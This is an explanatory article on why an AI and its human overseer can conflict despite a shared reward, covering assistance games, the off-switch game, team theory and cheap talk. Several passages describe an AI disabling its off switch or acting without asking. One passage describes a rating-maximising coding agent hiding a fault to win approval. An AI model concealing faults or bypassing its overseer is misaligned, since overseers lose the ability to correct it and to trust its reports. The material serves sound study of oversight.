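# Why an AI and its overseer can conflict under a shared reward when each holds private information

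## What does it mean for an AI and its overseer to share a reward?

An AI and its overseer, the human who can approve, correct or stop what it does, share a reward when the whole objective of both is the same payoff, which depends on the overseer's preferences. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on the objectives people really hold, consider this a favourable case because the AI gains nothing from a result that is bad for the overseer. The two can still end up working against each other, because the overseer knows what she values, while the AI often knows more about what its own action will do. Theories of such conflicts draw on team theory, the study of groups with one goal and scattered information, and on game-theoretic models of AI assistance that took shape in 2016.

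*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a chief executive with no technical background who supervises an AI coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the company's login module, then reads the codebase and finds a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen to overlap in a particular order. The rewrite would expose this fault, and some users would fail to log in under heavy traffic. The executive cannot read the code, and from what she knows the rewrite will probably help, so she has good reason to approve it. The fault gives the agent good reason to hold the rewrite back, but it does not know how she weighs reliability against speed, and she might accept a few failed logins for a faster service. If the agent simply stops, she sees an idle agent and a delayed improvement, and orders it to carry on. If they could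 tell each other everything they had observed, they would agree, because both judge the result by the same measure.

### The terms, in words and in symbols

An outcome is what happens after an action, such as a morning of failed logins. The reward value is a number measuring how good that outcome is for the overseer. An AI can observe every outcome without ever seeing a reward value, even though its objective is to maximize that value. The AI and the overseer "receive" a shared reward only in the sense that it counts as each one's own payoff.

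An AI can share a person's reward without sharing her tastes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and infers that she wants coffee. The robot should help her get coffee, but it doesn't need to want coffee for itself. According to the paper, her preferences stay private because people misstate their objectives. If they could write down the correct reward function, they could program it into the machine.

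Private information is what one party has observed and the other has not. Before either observes anything private, both hold the same probabilities, called the common prior. A policy pair consists of a rule for the AI and a rule for the overseer, each specifying what to do after every possible observation. The team optimum is the policy pair with the highest expected shared reward, given who observes what. An equilibrium is a policy pair in which neither party can gain by changing only its own rule. With a shared reward, every team optimum is an equilibrium, because a change that helped one party would raise the expected shared reward, which is already at its maximum. But an equilibrium can be worse than the team optimum, as the off-switch game below shows.

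In symbols, s is the state of the world and θ (theta) is the reward parameter, a description of what the overseer cares about that only she knows. Her action is a_H and the AI's action is a_AI. Both parties receive

R(s, a_H, a_AI; θ).

In the login case, s includes the race condition and θ includes the weight she puts on reliability. The reward depends on s and θ, but neither party knows both.

### The assistance game

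Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined these pieces in a model they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which most later authors call the assistance game. The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from the common prior. Only the overseer sees θ. At every step, both parties see the current state, choose their actions and receive the same reward R. Each then sees what the other did, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the two actions. Both parties try to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. The overseer's rule for choosing actions can use θ and the whole history of states and actions. The AI's rule can use only that history, which does not include reward values.

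A small example from the same paper shows why the two rules have to fit each other. The overseer and the AI produce paperclips and staples. She values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to paperclips. She goes first and can make two items in all. The AI watches her, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. An AI that began with every θ equally likely, and that expects her to make what she likes best, now estimates θ at 0.25 on average. It therefore makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, worth 1, and the AI's rule had been to respond to a mixed pair with 50 of each, the second round would have been worth 50. She would have given up 0.02 in the first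 round and raised the total from 46.92 to 51.

The shared reward gives the overseer a reason to teach and the AI a reason to learn, without either being told to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as a key property of the model. But the gesture helps only if the AI's rule interprets it correctly. The researchers add that the optimal policy pair is the best the overseer and AI can do if they coordinate perfectly before she observes θ, and that a real system must work without that guarantee.

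Sharing a reward removes conflict over goals but still leaves the AI and its overseer with a hard coordination problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human observes a preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing her action but not the preference. The two start with no common language. Each of her actions both earns reward and signals her preference, so a more informative action may earn less. The paper's algorithms approach 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists expect to be false.

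*AssistanceZero* (2025) uses assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. The appeal is that the assistant starts out uncertain about the user's goal and chooses actions that complement the user's, whereas an autocomplete tool only predicts what the user will do.

### Who sees what

In the original model, θ is the only private information. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the human "a full information agent" because she sees the state, the AI's actions and her own preferences. Having private information on only one side makes the mathematics much easier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the two-party problem reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot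 see the whole state, and that an optimal AI needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, analyse the more general case. The overseer still observes θ and the AI still does not, but the state is no longer fully visible to both. After each step, the overseer receives an observation o_H and the AI receives an observation o_AI, with a joint probability that depends on the new state and the actions just taken. Each party's policy can use only its own past observations and actions. Each may therefore know things about the world that the other does not, and either may act in ways that change what the other observes. A 2020 definition of assistance games already allowed for this, but Emmons and colleagues point out that the earlier work did not study the consequences.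 The convenient reduction also no longer applies. Finding an optimal policy pair is now as hard as the general problem of decentralised control, for which known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

The models also differ in whether the AI ever sees a reward value, a detail that is easy to miss.

| Model | Overseer observes | AI observes | Reward value visible to the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
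| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues: full observation | θ, the state, both actions | The state, both actions | No |
| Emmons and colleagues: partial observation | θ, her own observations | Its own observations | Only if an observation reveals it |
| Tong: private information on both sides | θ, the proposal, the outcome | The quality of its proposal, the proposal, the outcome | No |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues: repeated game | θ in each round, both actions | Both actions | Yes, after each round |

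### The off-switch game

The best-known argument that a shared reward leads an AI to accept oversight comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). It responds to an old worry in the field that a machine with almost any goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In the game, the AI is considering one action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the overseer, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can defer, announcing the action and waiting for the overseer to either allow it or switch the AI off. Or it can switch itself off.

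Let U be the value of the action to the overseer, and let shutdown be worth 0. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, restate the information in standard form: chance draws U, the human sees the draw and the robot does not. A rational overseer allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0). Averaged over the AI's uncertainty, acting is worth E[U], switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

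E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is never worse than the better of the other two choices, and it is better than both whenever the AI thinks U could be either good or bad.

An action might be worth +4 or −6 with equal chance. Acting yields an average of −1, and shutting down yields 0. If the AI defers, the overseer lets the +4 through and blocks the −6, for an average of +2. This is 2 more than shutting down, because the good action goes ahead, and 3 more than acting, because the overseer blocks the bad one.

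The advantage of deferring shrinks as the AI grows more confident, but it never becomes negative. With a 90 per cent chance of +4 and a 10 per cent chance of −6, acting has an expected value of 3 and deferring has an expected value of 3.6. The advantage falls to zero only when the AI is certain of the sign of U.

The argument depends on the link between the overseer's decision and U, the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast her with lightning. If lightning switched the AI off half the time, regardless of U, waiting in the first example would be worth −0.5, and the AI would do better to shut itself down. The AI can learn whether the action is good from a rational overseer's decision, and the inequality is a case of a theorem about single decision-makers, that free information never lowers expected value.

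The game also has the bad equilibrium mentioned above. Suppose the overseer always presses the switch, even on good actions, and the AI always shuts itself down. The AI cannot gain by changing its rule alone, since waiting for her decision would also give it 0 and acting would give it −1. She cannot gain by changing hers either, because the AI never consults her. Both get 0, although they could get 2. The original analysis rules out this equilibrium by assuming that she would decide rationally if the AI did ask.

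### What the baseline takes for granted

Wängberg and colleagues relax that assumption by allowing for an overseer who sometimes picks the worse option. If she chooses correctly with probability p in both cases, deferring in the first example has an expected reward of 2p − 3(1 − p), which is better than shutting down only when p is above 0.6. "The Off-Switch Game", which introduced the original game, gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The paper also warns designers against inflating the AI's uncertainty to make it more deferential, because past a certain point the AI achieves less even though it defers more.

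The result also depends on less visible conditions. Asking carries no penalty in the game, and in the example any penalty above 2 would outweigh the benefit. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms the result for a fully rational human, but notes that a commonly known prior is unlikely in real applications. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth makes the more basic objection that an AI might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn our actual preferences from us. A shared reward alone does not answer his first point, because that point is about how the agent makes decisions. The theorem covers an agent that maximises expected value and trusts the overseer's choice as evidence, but it does not show that a trained system fits that description.

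The most important remaining assumption here is that the overseer knows everything the AI knows. It is implicit in the statement that she knows U, because to know what an action is worth to her, she must know both what she values and what the action will do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) makes this assumption explicit. In its terms, the AI in the original game has "redundant observations", which means that once we know what the overseer has observed, the AI's observation adds nothing about the state. A footnote in *The Off-Switch Game* does mention that the human and robot may have different information about the world, but the danger it describes is a robot that lacks a key fact the human has.

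The guarantee fails when the AI, rather than the overseer, has the private information. For example, the action might still be worth +4 or −6 with equal probability, with the lower value occurring when there is a fault. Both parties know these values, but only the AI can see whether there is a fault. If the AI always defers, its request tells the overseer nothing about the fault. She calculates an average value of −1 and presses the switch, so deferring earns 0. The AI would earn an average of 2 if it acted when it found no fault and shut itself down when it found one.

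That version is also one-sided, since it leaves her with no private information to contribute. In the login case, only the executive knows θ and only the agent knows about the race condition, so neither knows U. From here on, we assume the overseer does not know everything the AI knows.

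## Where can conflict come from if both want the same thing?

In the 1950s the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to study groups whose members want the same result but know different things, which they called teams. In the 2018 edition of *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner describes the members of a team as having common interests and beliefs, while each controls different decisions and may act on different information. An AI and its overseer are a team if they share a reward and a common prior. The overseer's preferences then count as a part of the state of the world that only she observes.

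### How a team chooses its rules

Radner and Marschak (1955) circulated an early version of the theory in a discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems*, which became a journal article in 1962. Their 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, treated information as something an organisation can design. According to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026), the book also weighed timeliness against completeness, since acting early on some of the facts may serve a team better than waiting for all of them.

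In a team problem, chance picks a state of the world, and an information structure determines what each member observes in it. An organiser then looks for the team optimum. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, compare the organiser to a systems engineer programming a set of computers that have limited capacity to communicate with each other. They deliberately leave aside what would induce a manager to follow the organiser's rule or report accurately.

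A team optimum is always an equilibrium, and the reason is easy to put in symbols. Write J(π_H, π_AI) for the expected shared reward when the overseer follows the rule π_H and the AI follows the rule π_AI, and mark the team optimum with stars. Then

J(π_H*, π_AI*) ≥ J(π_H, π_AI) for every π_H and π_AI.

The inequality also holds when only one party changes its policy, so neither can gain by changing alone. Since both receive the same payoff J, they rank all policy pairs in the same order and have no reason to disagree about which pair to choose before either observes anything.

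Conflict can arise in four ways even when the AI and its overseer share a reward. First, they may agree on the rules for choosing actions but disagree about a particular action after each has seen private information. Second, they may agree on which pair of rules is best without ever having chosen a pair together. Third, they share a single expected reward J only if they calculate it from the same prior. Fourth, J describes the AI's objective only if the AI pursues the reward itself rather than a signal that stands for it.

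| Source of conflict | What it could look like in the login case | Would pooling every observation end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different observations | The agent knows about the race condition, and the executive knows how much failed logins matter | Yes |
| A poor equilibrium | The agent pauses as a warning, and the executive takes the pause for idleness | Usually, though they may still need to agree on who does what |
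| Different priors | Both read the same test results, but the agent started with more faith in rewrites | Not necessarily |
| A substitute objective | The agent earns a high rating if the launch looks good, whatever happens to users later | No |

### Different observations

Suppose an action is worth x + y to the overseer. The AI sees x, which is +3 or −3, and the overseer sees y, which is −5, −1, +1 or +5. Each number is equally likely to take any of its values, and the two are independent. Since both average zero, each party's best estimate of the total is the number it has seen.

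One day the AI sees +3 and the overseer sees −5. The AI expects acting to do some good, and the overseer expects it to do serious harm. They can settle this without either giving up anything it wanted, by telling each other what they saw. Both then get a total of −2 and want to drop the action. If the overseer had seen −1 instead, the total would have been +2, and she would have been the one to change her mind.

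The AI and its overseer often cannot tell each other everything. Suppose the AI can only propose the action or stay silent, and the overseer can only approve or block a proposal. If either made the decision alone, the average reward would be 1.5. The best pair of rules earns 1.75. Under these rules, the AI proposes only when x is +3, and the overseer blocks only when y is −5. She approves when y is −1, although she would reject the action based on y alone, because she can infer from the proposal that x is +3. If they could pool all their information, the average would be 2. The 0.25 difference comes from the case in which x is −3 and y is +5, where the action is worth taking but the AI never proposes it.

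Under these rules, the AI will sometimes press for an action that the overseer blocks. Both are following the best rules available to them, even though this looks like a conflict to an observer. A veto alone is therefore poor evidence that the AI has the wrong objective, or even that the two have coordinated badly.

*Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* compares a team that cannot share all its information to one rational person with imperfect recall. That person sees x, decides whether to make a proposal, forgets x, and then sees y. She still wants the same thing as her earlier self, but she can no longer use everything she once knew.

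Pooling information doesn't always require sharing all of it. Groves and Radner studied a team in which each enterprise manager knows the production conditions at one enterprise, and a resource manager knows the total supply of a scarce resource. In one arrangement, the resource manager announces a price and each enterprise replies with the amount it would demand at that price. Expected output is exactly as high as if the enterprises had sent the resource manager all their production data. Complete communication among all the managers would raise expected output further, but as the number of enterprises grows, that extra gain becomes negligible relative to the gain from the price and demand messages. The exact result depends on quadratic production functions, so it doesn't carry over directly to a coding agent. But it shows that a message can be much shorter than the facts behind it and still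 contain everything the other party's decision depends on.

### A poor equilibrium

The earlier action is worth +4 without a fault and −6 with one. The two cases are equally likely, and only the AI can see which holds. This time the AI can show the overseer a red or green light before she decides. It could show red for a fault, with her going ahead only on green, or show green for a fault, with her going ahead only on red. Either code earns them an average of 2, so the shared reward gives them no reason to prefer one over the other.

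Problems arise when the two parties use different codes. If the AI shows red for a fault and the overseer thinks red means safe, she goes ahead only when there is a fault, and the average reward is −3. Either party's rule could achieve the best team result with a partner who used the same code. This pair of rules isn't an equilibrium, because either party could fix the problem by switching codes, but if both switched at once they would be no better off.

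The overseer and the AI can also get stuck in a bad pair of strategies, much as in the off-switch game. The overseer ignores the light and always stops the action, and the AI always shows red. They earn 0, and neither can improve on that by changing strategy alone, because the overseer would ignore an informative light and can learn nothing from one that is always red.

Team theorists call a policy pair like this person-by-person optimal, meaning that no member can gain by deviating alone. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) states this more formally. With a shared reward, it is the same as an equilibrium. The x + y example has a less obvious equilibrium, in which the AI always proposes the action and the overseer approves whenever her own number is positive. They earn 1.5 and could earn 1.75, but only if both change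 their policies. The AI gains nothing by withholding the proposal when x is −3, because y averages +3 in the cases she approves, so the total averages zero. The overseer gains nothing by approving when y is −1, because the AI always proposes and she therefore learns nothing about x from the proposal.

Radner's 1962 article showed when this cannot happen. As *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) summarises it, in a class of static teams whose costs are smooth and strictly convex in the actions, the only person-by-person optimal solution is the team optimum. In terms of reward, the payoff is then a smooth hill with a single peak. A climber who cannot get higher by moving only north or south, or only east or west, must be at the top. If the hill instead had a sharp diagonal ridge, the climber could be stuck there well below the peak. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams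 and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) notes that Radner's theorem also needs a technical condition that fails in some applications, and that later work relaxed this condition.

The theorem doesn't cover the warning light, for two reasons. First, the light's colours are separate choices, so the payoff has two peaks and no smooth path between them. Second, the AI's action determines what the overseer sees, whereas the theorem assumes a static team, in which chance alone determines what each member observes. Most oversight has this second feature, because an AI that asks, reports or pauses changes its overseer's information.

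Emmons and colleagues point out that an assistance game can have several optimal policy pairs, because the two parties may be able to communicate in different ways. They suggest that some pairs are more plausible because they require simpler behaviour from the human. Most people already expect red to mean danger, but executives have no similar convention for what it means when a coding agent stops work halfway through a task.

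### Why willing partners can miss the team optimum

The obvious remedy is to choose both rules in advance. In the x + y example, the AI has two possible observations and two choices after each, so it has 4 possible rules. The overseer has four possible observations and therefore 16 possible rules. That makes 64 pairs, which is few enough to check by hand.

The number of possible rules grows rapidly with the number of steps in the task, because a rule must specify an action for every possible history of observations. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, a five-step task has 62 such histories. Each party then has 2^62 possible rules, more than four quintillion.

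A single agent can often handle a large number of options by working backwards from the end of the task to find the best action for each of its beliefs. An AI working with an overseer can't do this alone, because its best action depends on how she will respond to observations it hasn't seen, and hers likewise depends on the AI's rule for acting on its own observations. A planner therefore generally has to choose the two complete rules jointly.

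Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000), proved how hard it can be to coordinate agents that share a reward but hold private information. Their proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square floor, where only some types of tile may lie next to each other. Each agent sees only its own randomly chosen position on the floor and names a tile for it, without communicating with the other. The team loses a point if the agents name different tiles for the same position, tiles that may not lie next to each other for neighbouring positions, or the wrong tile for the starting corner. They can be certain of losing nothing only if both follow the same legal tiling of the entire floor. The game can specify a position in a few steps, one binary digit at a time, so a short description of the game can represent an exponentially large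 floor.

Planning for two agents with separate observations is NEXP-complete. It is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Planning for one agent that sees the whole state can be done in polynomial time. Planning for one agent with a partial view is harder, but probably much easier than planning for two. The theorem assumes that a planner with full knowledge of the model writes both agents' rules beforehand, so the difficulty doesn't come from distrust or reluctance.

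*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) cites a proof that even a simple decision for two agents is NP-hard when one agent has at least two actions and the other has at least three, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. The off-switch game has exactly that many actions, since the overseer can allow or stop and the AI can act, defer or shut down. The game is still easy to solve because its information is very simple.

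These results concern the worst case, and some teams have a structure that makes the optimum easy to find. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites Radner's finding that when all the uncertain quantities follow a bell curve and the cost is quadratic, some optimal policies are linear. Each member can then choose its action by multiplying what it observes by fixed numbers. Nobody has shown that supervising a coding agent has a structure this convenient.

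### Different priors

Suppose success is worth +1 and failure −2. If the probability of success is p, the expected value is p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. The AI puts p at 0.9 and expects +0.7, while the overseer puts it at 0.4 and expects −0.8. The AI therefore wants to go ahead and the overseer wants it not to, even though they agree on what success and failure are worth.

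The AI and its overseer may have seen different evidence. Suppose both began by treating every success rate as equally likely, then the AI saw eight successes in eight tests and the overseer saw one success in three. With that prior, the probability of another success is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of tests plus two, which is 0.9 for the AI and 0.4 for the overseer. If they pool their tests, they have nine successes in eleven, and both estimate the probability at about 0.77. They then agree that the action has an expected value of +0.31, which ends the conflict.

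But they may have held these probabilities before seeing any tests. Suppose each holds its opinion as firmly as if it had seen ten earlier trials, with nine successes in the AI's case and four in the overseer's. They then watch ten new trials together, and seven succeed. The AI now puts p at 0.8 and expects +0.4, while the overseer puts it at 0.55 and expects −0.35, so they still disagree about what to do after seeing the same evidence. If they instead watched a hundred trials and seventy succeeded, both would narrowly favour going ahead, but a company wouldn't rewrite its login module a hundred times to settle the question.

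Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge, even if they based those probabilities on quite different information. Common knowledge means that both know a fact, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

The proof starts from a set of possible states, itself common knowledge, throughout which the AI would give the same probability of success, q, and the overseer would give the same probability, r. Such a set exists if both probabilities are common knowledge. The set divides into the situations that the AI can tell apart, and since the probability of success is q in each of them, it is q for the whole set. By the same reasoning, dividing the set into the situations that the overseer can tell apart gives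 a probability of r for the whole set. If the AI and the overseer have a common prior, the set has only one probability of success, so q and r are equal. The same averaging works for the expected value of an action, so if they have a common prior and both expected values are common knowledge, they cannot go on disagreeing about whether the action is worth taking.

The assumptions are demanding. Aumann gives an example in which two people know each other's probabilities, 1/2 and 1/3, and still differ, because the one who holds 1/3 is unsure whether the other knows that figure. In another example, two people each toss the same coin four times, without knowing how many tosses the other has made. One gets three heads and the other gets one, so they report probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 for heads on the next toss. Neither can tell whether the other's figure is based on one toss or many, so they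 may have to exchange revised figures several times before they agree.

Even when an AI and its overseer agree, they may not have used what they know, so it is safer for them to exchange facts than conclusions. Suppose an update is worth +4 if two machines run the same version of a program and −6 if they don't. Each machine is equally likely to run either of two versions. The AI knows the version on one machine, and the overseer knows the version on the other. Each puts the chance of a match at one half and expects −1 from the update, so they agree not to install it, and comparing estimates would not change their minds. If they compared the versions instead, they would install the update only when it works and earn an average of 2.

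It is unclear how often people, or people and machines, have a common prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people should assign different probabilities only if they have different information. Aumann admits that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. He adds that they may instead suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. An overseer may well suspect an AI of such errors, with good reason.

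The earlier proof about team optima requires a common prior. Basar (1985), in *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models*, observes that team members who start from different probabilities calculate different expected costs, even though they share the same cost function. They no longer have a single J to maximise, and the problem becomes a game between parties with different objectives. With a common prior, the team-optimal solution is the same whether the two decide as equals or one announces a rule and the other responds. This no longer holds when their priors differ, so an overseer may get a different result by fixing her rule before the AI chooses its own.

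### A substitute objective

In all the cases so far, the AI pursues the overseer's reward, though it may be wrong about what that reward is. An AI can instead pursue a signal that usually accompanies the reward. Suppose the coding agent's objective is the rating the executive gives on launch day. The race condition causes failures only under heavy traffic, which may be weeks away. An agent that maximises the rating will release the rewrite even if it knows about the fault and exactly how much she cares about reliability. Pooling their information wouldn't resolve the conflict, and the agent has a reason to prevent it, because reporting the fault would lower the rating.

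The overseer's approval can also matter a great deal to an AI that shares her reward. In the off-switch game, the AI waits for her decision because it is evidence about the value of the action. The AI has no reason to get her approval by hiding a fault, since that approval would no longer be evidence of the action's value. For an agent that maximises ratings, approval is the goal. The two agents may behave identically when the overseer can see everything that matters, but differently when she has to judge from partial observations.

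Team theory sets this problem aside by assuming that every member works for the common payoff. Groves took it up in *Incentives in Teams* (1973), observing that employees far down the hierarchy of a large organisation may pursue objectives quite different from its goals, particularly when its leaders lack the information to monitor them. According to Groves and Radner, he showed that a suitable definition of each enterprise's profit would lead its manager to follow the team's rules. His remedy was to change what the manager was paid for, since giving the manager more information would not have changed the manager's motive.

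Economists have used models of cheap talk to study how differing interests affect communication. In these models, messages have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 article by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, introduced the standard model. Applied to an AI and its overseer, the model has the AI observe a number t, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and send a message. The overseer then chooses a number as her action. She wants the action to equal t, but the AI's objective favours t + b, where b is the difference between their interests. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one it prefers.

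If b is above zero, the AI cannot credibly report the exact number, because if the overseer believed every report, the AI would have a reason to add b to t each time. It can still credibly report a range. With b at 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "low" for values below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The overseer responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When t is exactly 0.3, the AI would like an action of 0.4, which is halfway between her two responses, so it is indifferent between the messages. Below 0.3 it prefers to send "low", and above 0.3 it prefers to send "high". As b grows, the overseer learns less from the messages, and once b reaches 0.25 she learns nothing from them in any equilibrium.

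When b is zero, the AI and its overseer want the same thing. Full disclosure is then an equilibrium, because the AI has no reason to mislead an overseer who will use the truth as the AI would want. But ignoring every message is also an equilibrium, as it was with the warning light. An AI whose messages are uninformative may therefore have a different objective, or it may share the overseer's reward and be stuck in a bad convention. If it shares her reward, the two can fix this by agreeing on what the messages mean. If b is 0.25 or more, such an agreement won't help until someone changes the AI's objective or gives the overseer a way to check what it tells her.

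## When should an AI that shares the overseer's reward act without asking?

Garber and colleagues drop the original off-switch game's assumption that the overseer knows everything the AI knows, but keep the shared reward. In their partially observable off-switch game, the state of the world, which includes what the overseer values, is drawn at random, and each party observes some part of it. As in the original game, the AI then acts at once, waits for the overseer's decision or switches itself off. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead, but not on who decided, so asking the overseer does not itself lower the payoff.

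A powerful machine might act at once by disabling its off switch, and an office assistant might do so by running a script without showing a confirmation box. Both count as the same action in the model because the overseer has no say in what happens.

### The File Deletion Game

An overseer wants to delete some files with the AI's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works on just one of the two versions. It is equally likely to be legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Leaving the code alone is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

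| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Success is worth more on version 2.0 because that version runs faster. Legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, but modern code crashes the old version.

Suppose the AI always asks. If the overseer has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she blocks it. If she has version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she approves. The code runs only on version 2.0, and the average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

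They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code, while the overseer keeps the same rule. The code then runs in every case except the crash, so the average reward is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The AI has nine possible rules and the overseer has four, and each of the other 35 pairs gives a lower average. If the two could pool what they know, they would run the code only when it matched the system, and their average reward would be 2.

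Asking about legacy code would lower the average reward, because the overseer's answers suit modern code. She would block legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails. From the AI's point of view, the average reward is −0.5 if it asks and +1 if it runs the legacy code without asking.

The AI asks only about modern code, so when it asks, the overseer can infer that its code is modern. If she has version 2.0, she can approve knowing that she will get +5. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication, in which waiting can carry one bit of information. In this game she would give the same answers without the inference, so the improvement comes entirely from the AI not asking about legacy code. In the earlier x + y example, the inference did change her answer.

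The same comparison works for any game of this kind. As before, U is the value of the action and not acting is worth 0. Acting and waiting lead to the same result whenever the overseer would approve, so they differ only in the cases she would block:

value of acting − value of waiting = E[U × 1(she would block) | what the AI observed].

The term 1(she would block) equals 1 when she would block the action and 0 otherwise. If the action is good on average in the cases she would block, given what the AI has seen, the AI does better by acting than by waiting. This can't happen in the original game, because a rational overseer who knows U blocks only harmful actions. A matching test applies to switching off, which is better than waiting when the action is bad on average in the cases she would approve. Legacy code fails both tests, and the AI runs it because +1 is better than 0.

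An overseer who understood the game would choose this arrangement herself before looking at her computer, by telling the AI to run legacy code without asking. She would be right to give this permission even though, one time in four, she would then see the AI run code she would have blocked had she known about it.

### When one party knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues prove two results about the extreme cases. If the AI's observations add nothing to the overseer's, some team optimum has the AI always defer. If the overseer's observations add nothing to the AI's, some team optimum has the AI never defer. Neither result requires the AI or the overseer to know the full state. In the first case, always deferring can be optimal even when the overseer is unsure about an action.

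If the AI's observation is only a noisy version of the overseer's, she could add the same kind of noise to her own observation and follow any rule the AI might have followed, without knowing exactly what the AI saw. Letting her decide alone therefore loses no expected reward.

According to the results, the better-informed party can decide alone without loss, but other arrangements may do equally well. For instance, an AI that is certain an action is good gets the same payoff whether it acts or asks a rational overseer who is also certain.

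An AI may be able to work out the overseer's observation only in some situations. Garber and colleagues show that it can still decide alone in those situations without lowering the team's best payoff. In the File Deletion Game, an AI that found the version number in a log file would no longer need to ask about modern code that day. It could run the code on version 2.0 and discard it on version 1.0.

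Most cases of interest, including the login case, lie between the extremes, because neither party's observation is redundant.

### What better information guarantees

A fully informed AI never asks, and an AI with a fully informed overseer always asks. Between these extremes, giving the overseer more information, or the AI less, may not make the AI ask more. A theorem about teams partly supports the expectation that it would, but the theorem is about payoffs, not how often the AI asks.

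Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, worked out when one arrangement of information is better than another for players who want the same thing. Garber and colleagues apply this result to off-switch games, where a more informative arrangement never lowers the best payoff the team can achieve. If one arrangement is not more informative than another, its best payoff is lower than the other's in at least one off-switch game.

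Informally, one arrangement is more informative than another if the second is a blurred copy of the first. The theorem requires each party's observation to be blurred separately. A shared random draw, such as a coin toss that both parties see, may determine how to blur the two observations, but the draw must be independent of the state. A team with the sharper observations can then always match the payoff of a team with the blurred ones, by blurring its own observations in the same way and following the other team's rules. It doesn't need the shared coin, because at least one result of the toss must do as well as the average, and the team can agree in advance to act as if that result had come up.

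An example from Garber and colleagues shows why this condition is needed. Chance picks two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. The action is worth +2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. When the overseer sees the first number and the AI sees the second, their best average payoff is 3/4. Now suppose the AI sees nothing and the overseer sees only whether the numbers differ. Neither knows either number, but the overseer can approve exactly the right actions, so the payoff rises to 1. Producing these new observations from the original ones discards information, but it also requires combining the two numbers, which the overseer and the AI couldn't do themselves. This isn't blurring in the theorem's sense, because it gives the overseer the one fact the pair needed.

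The theorem also concerns the best payoff a team can reach. An AI and overseer stuck in a poor equilibrium may gain nothing from better observations until they find a better pair of rules.

### How better information can make the AI ask less

In Garber and colleagues' variant of the File Deletion Game, the version is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B. As before, only the AI sees the type of code.

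| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the overseer sees only the first digit of the version number. She blocks the code if that digit is 1, because running it is then worth −0.75 on average, and approves it if the digit is 2. The AI does best by always asking, since she then approves exactly when both types of code work, and the average payoff is 1.

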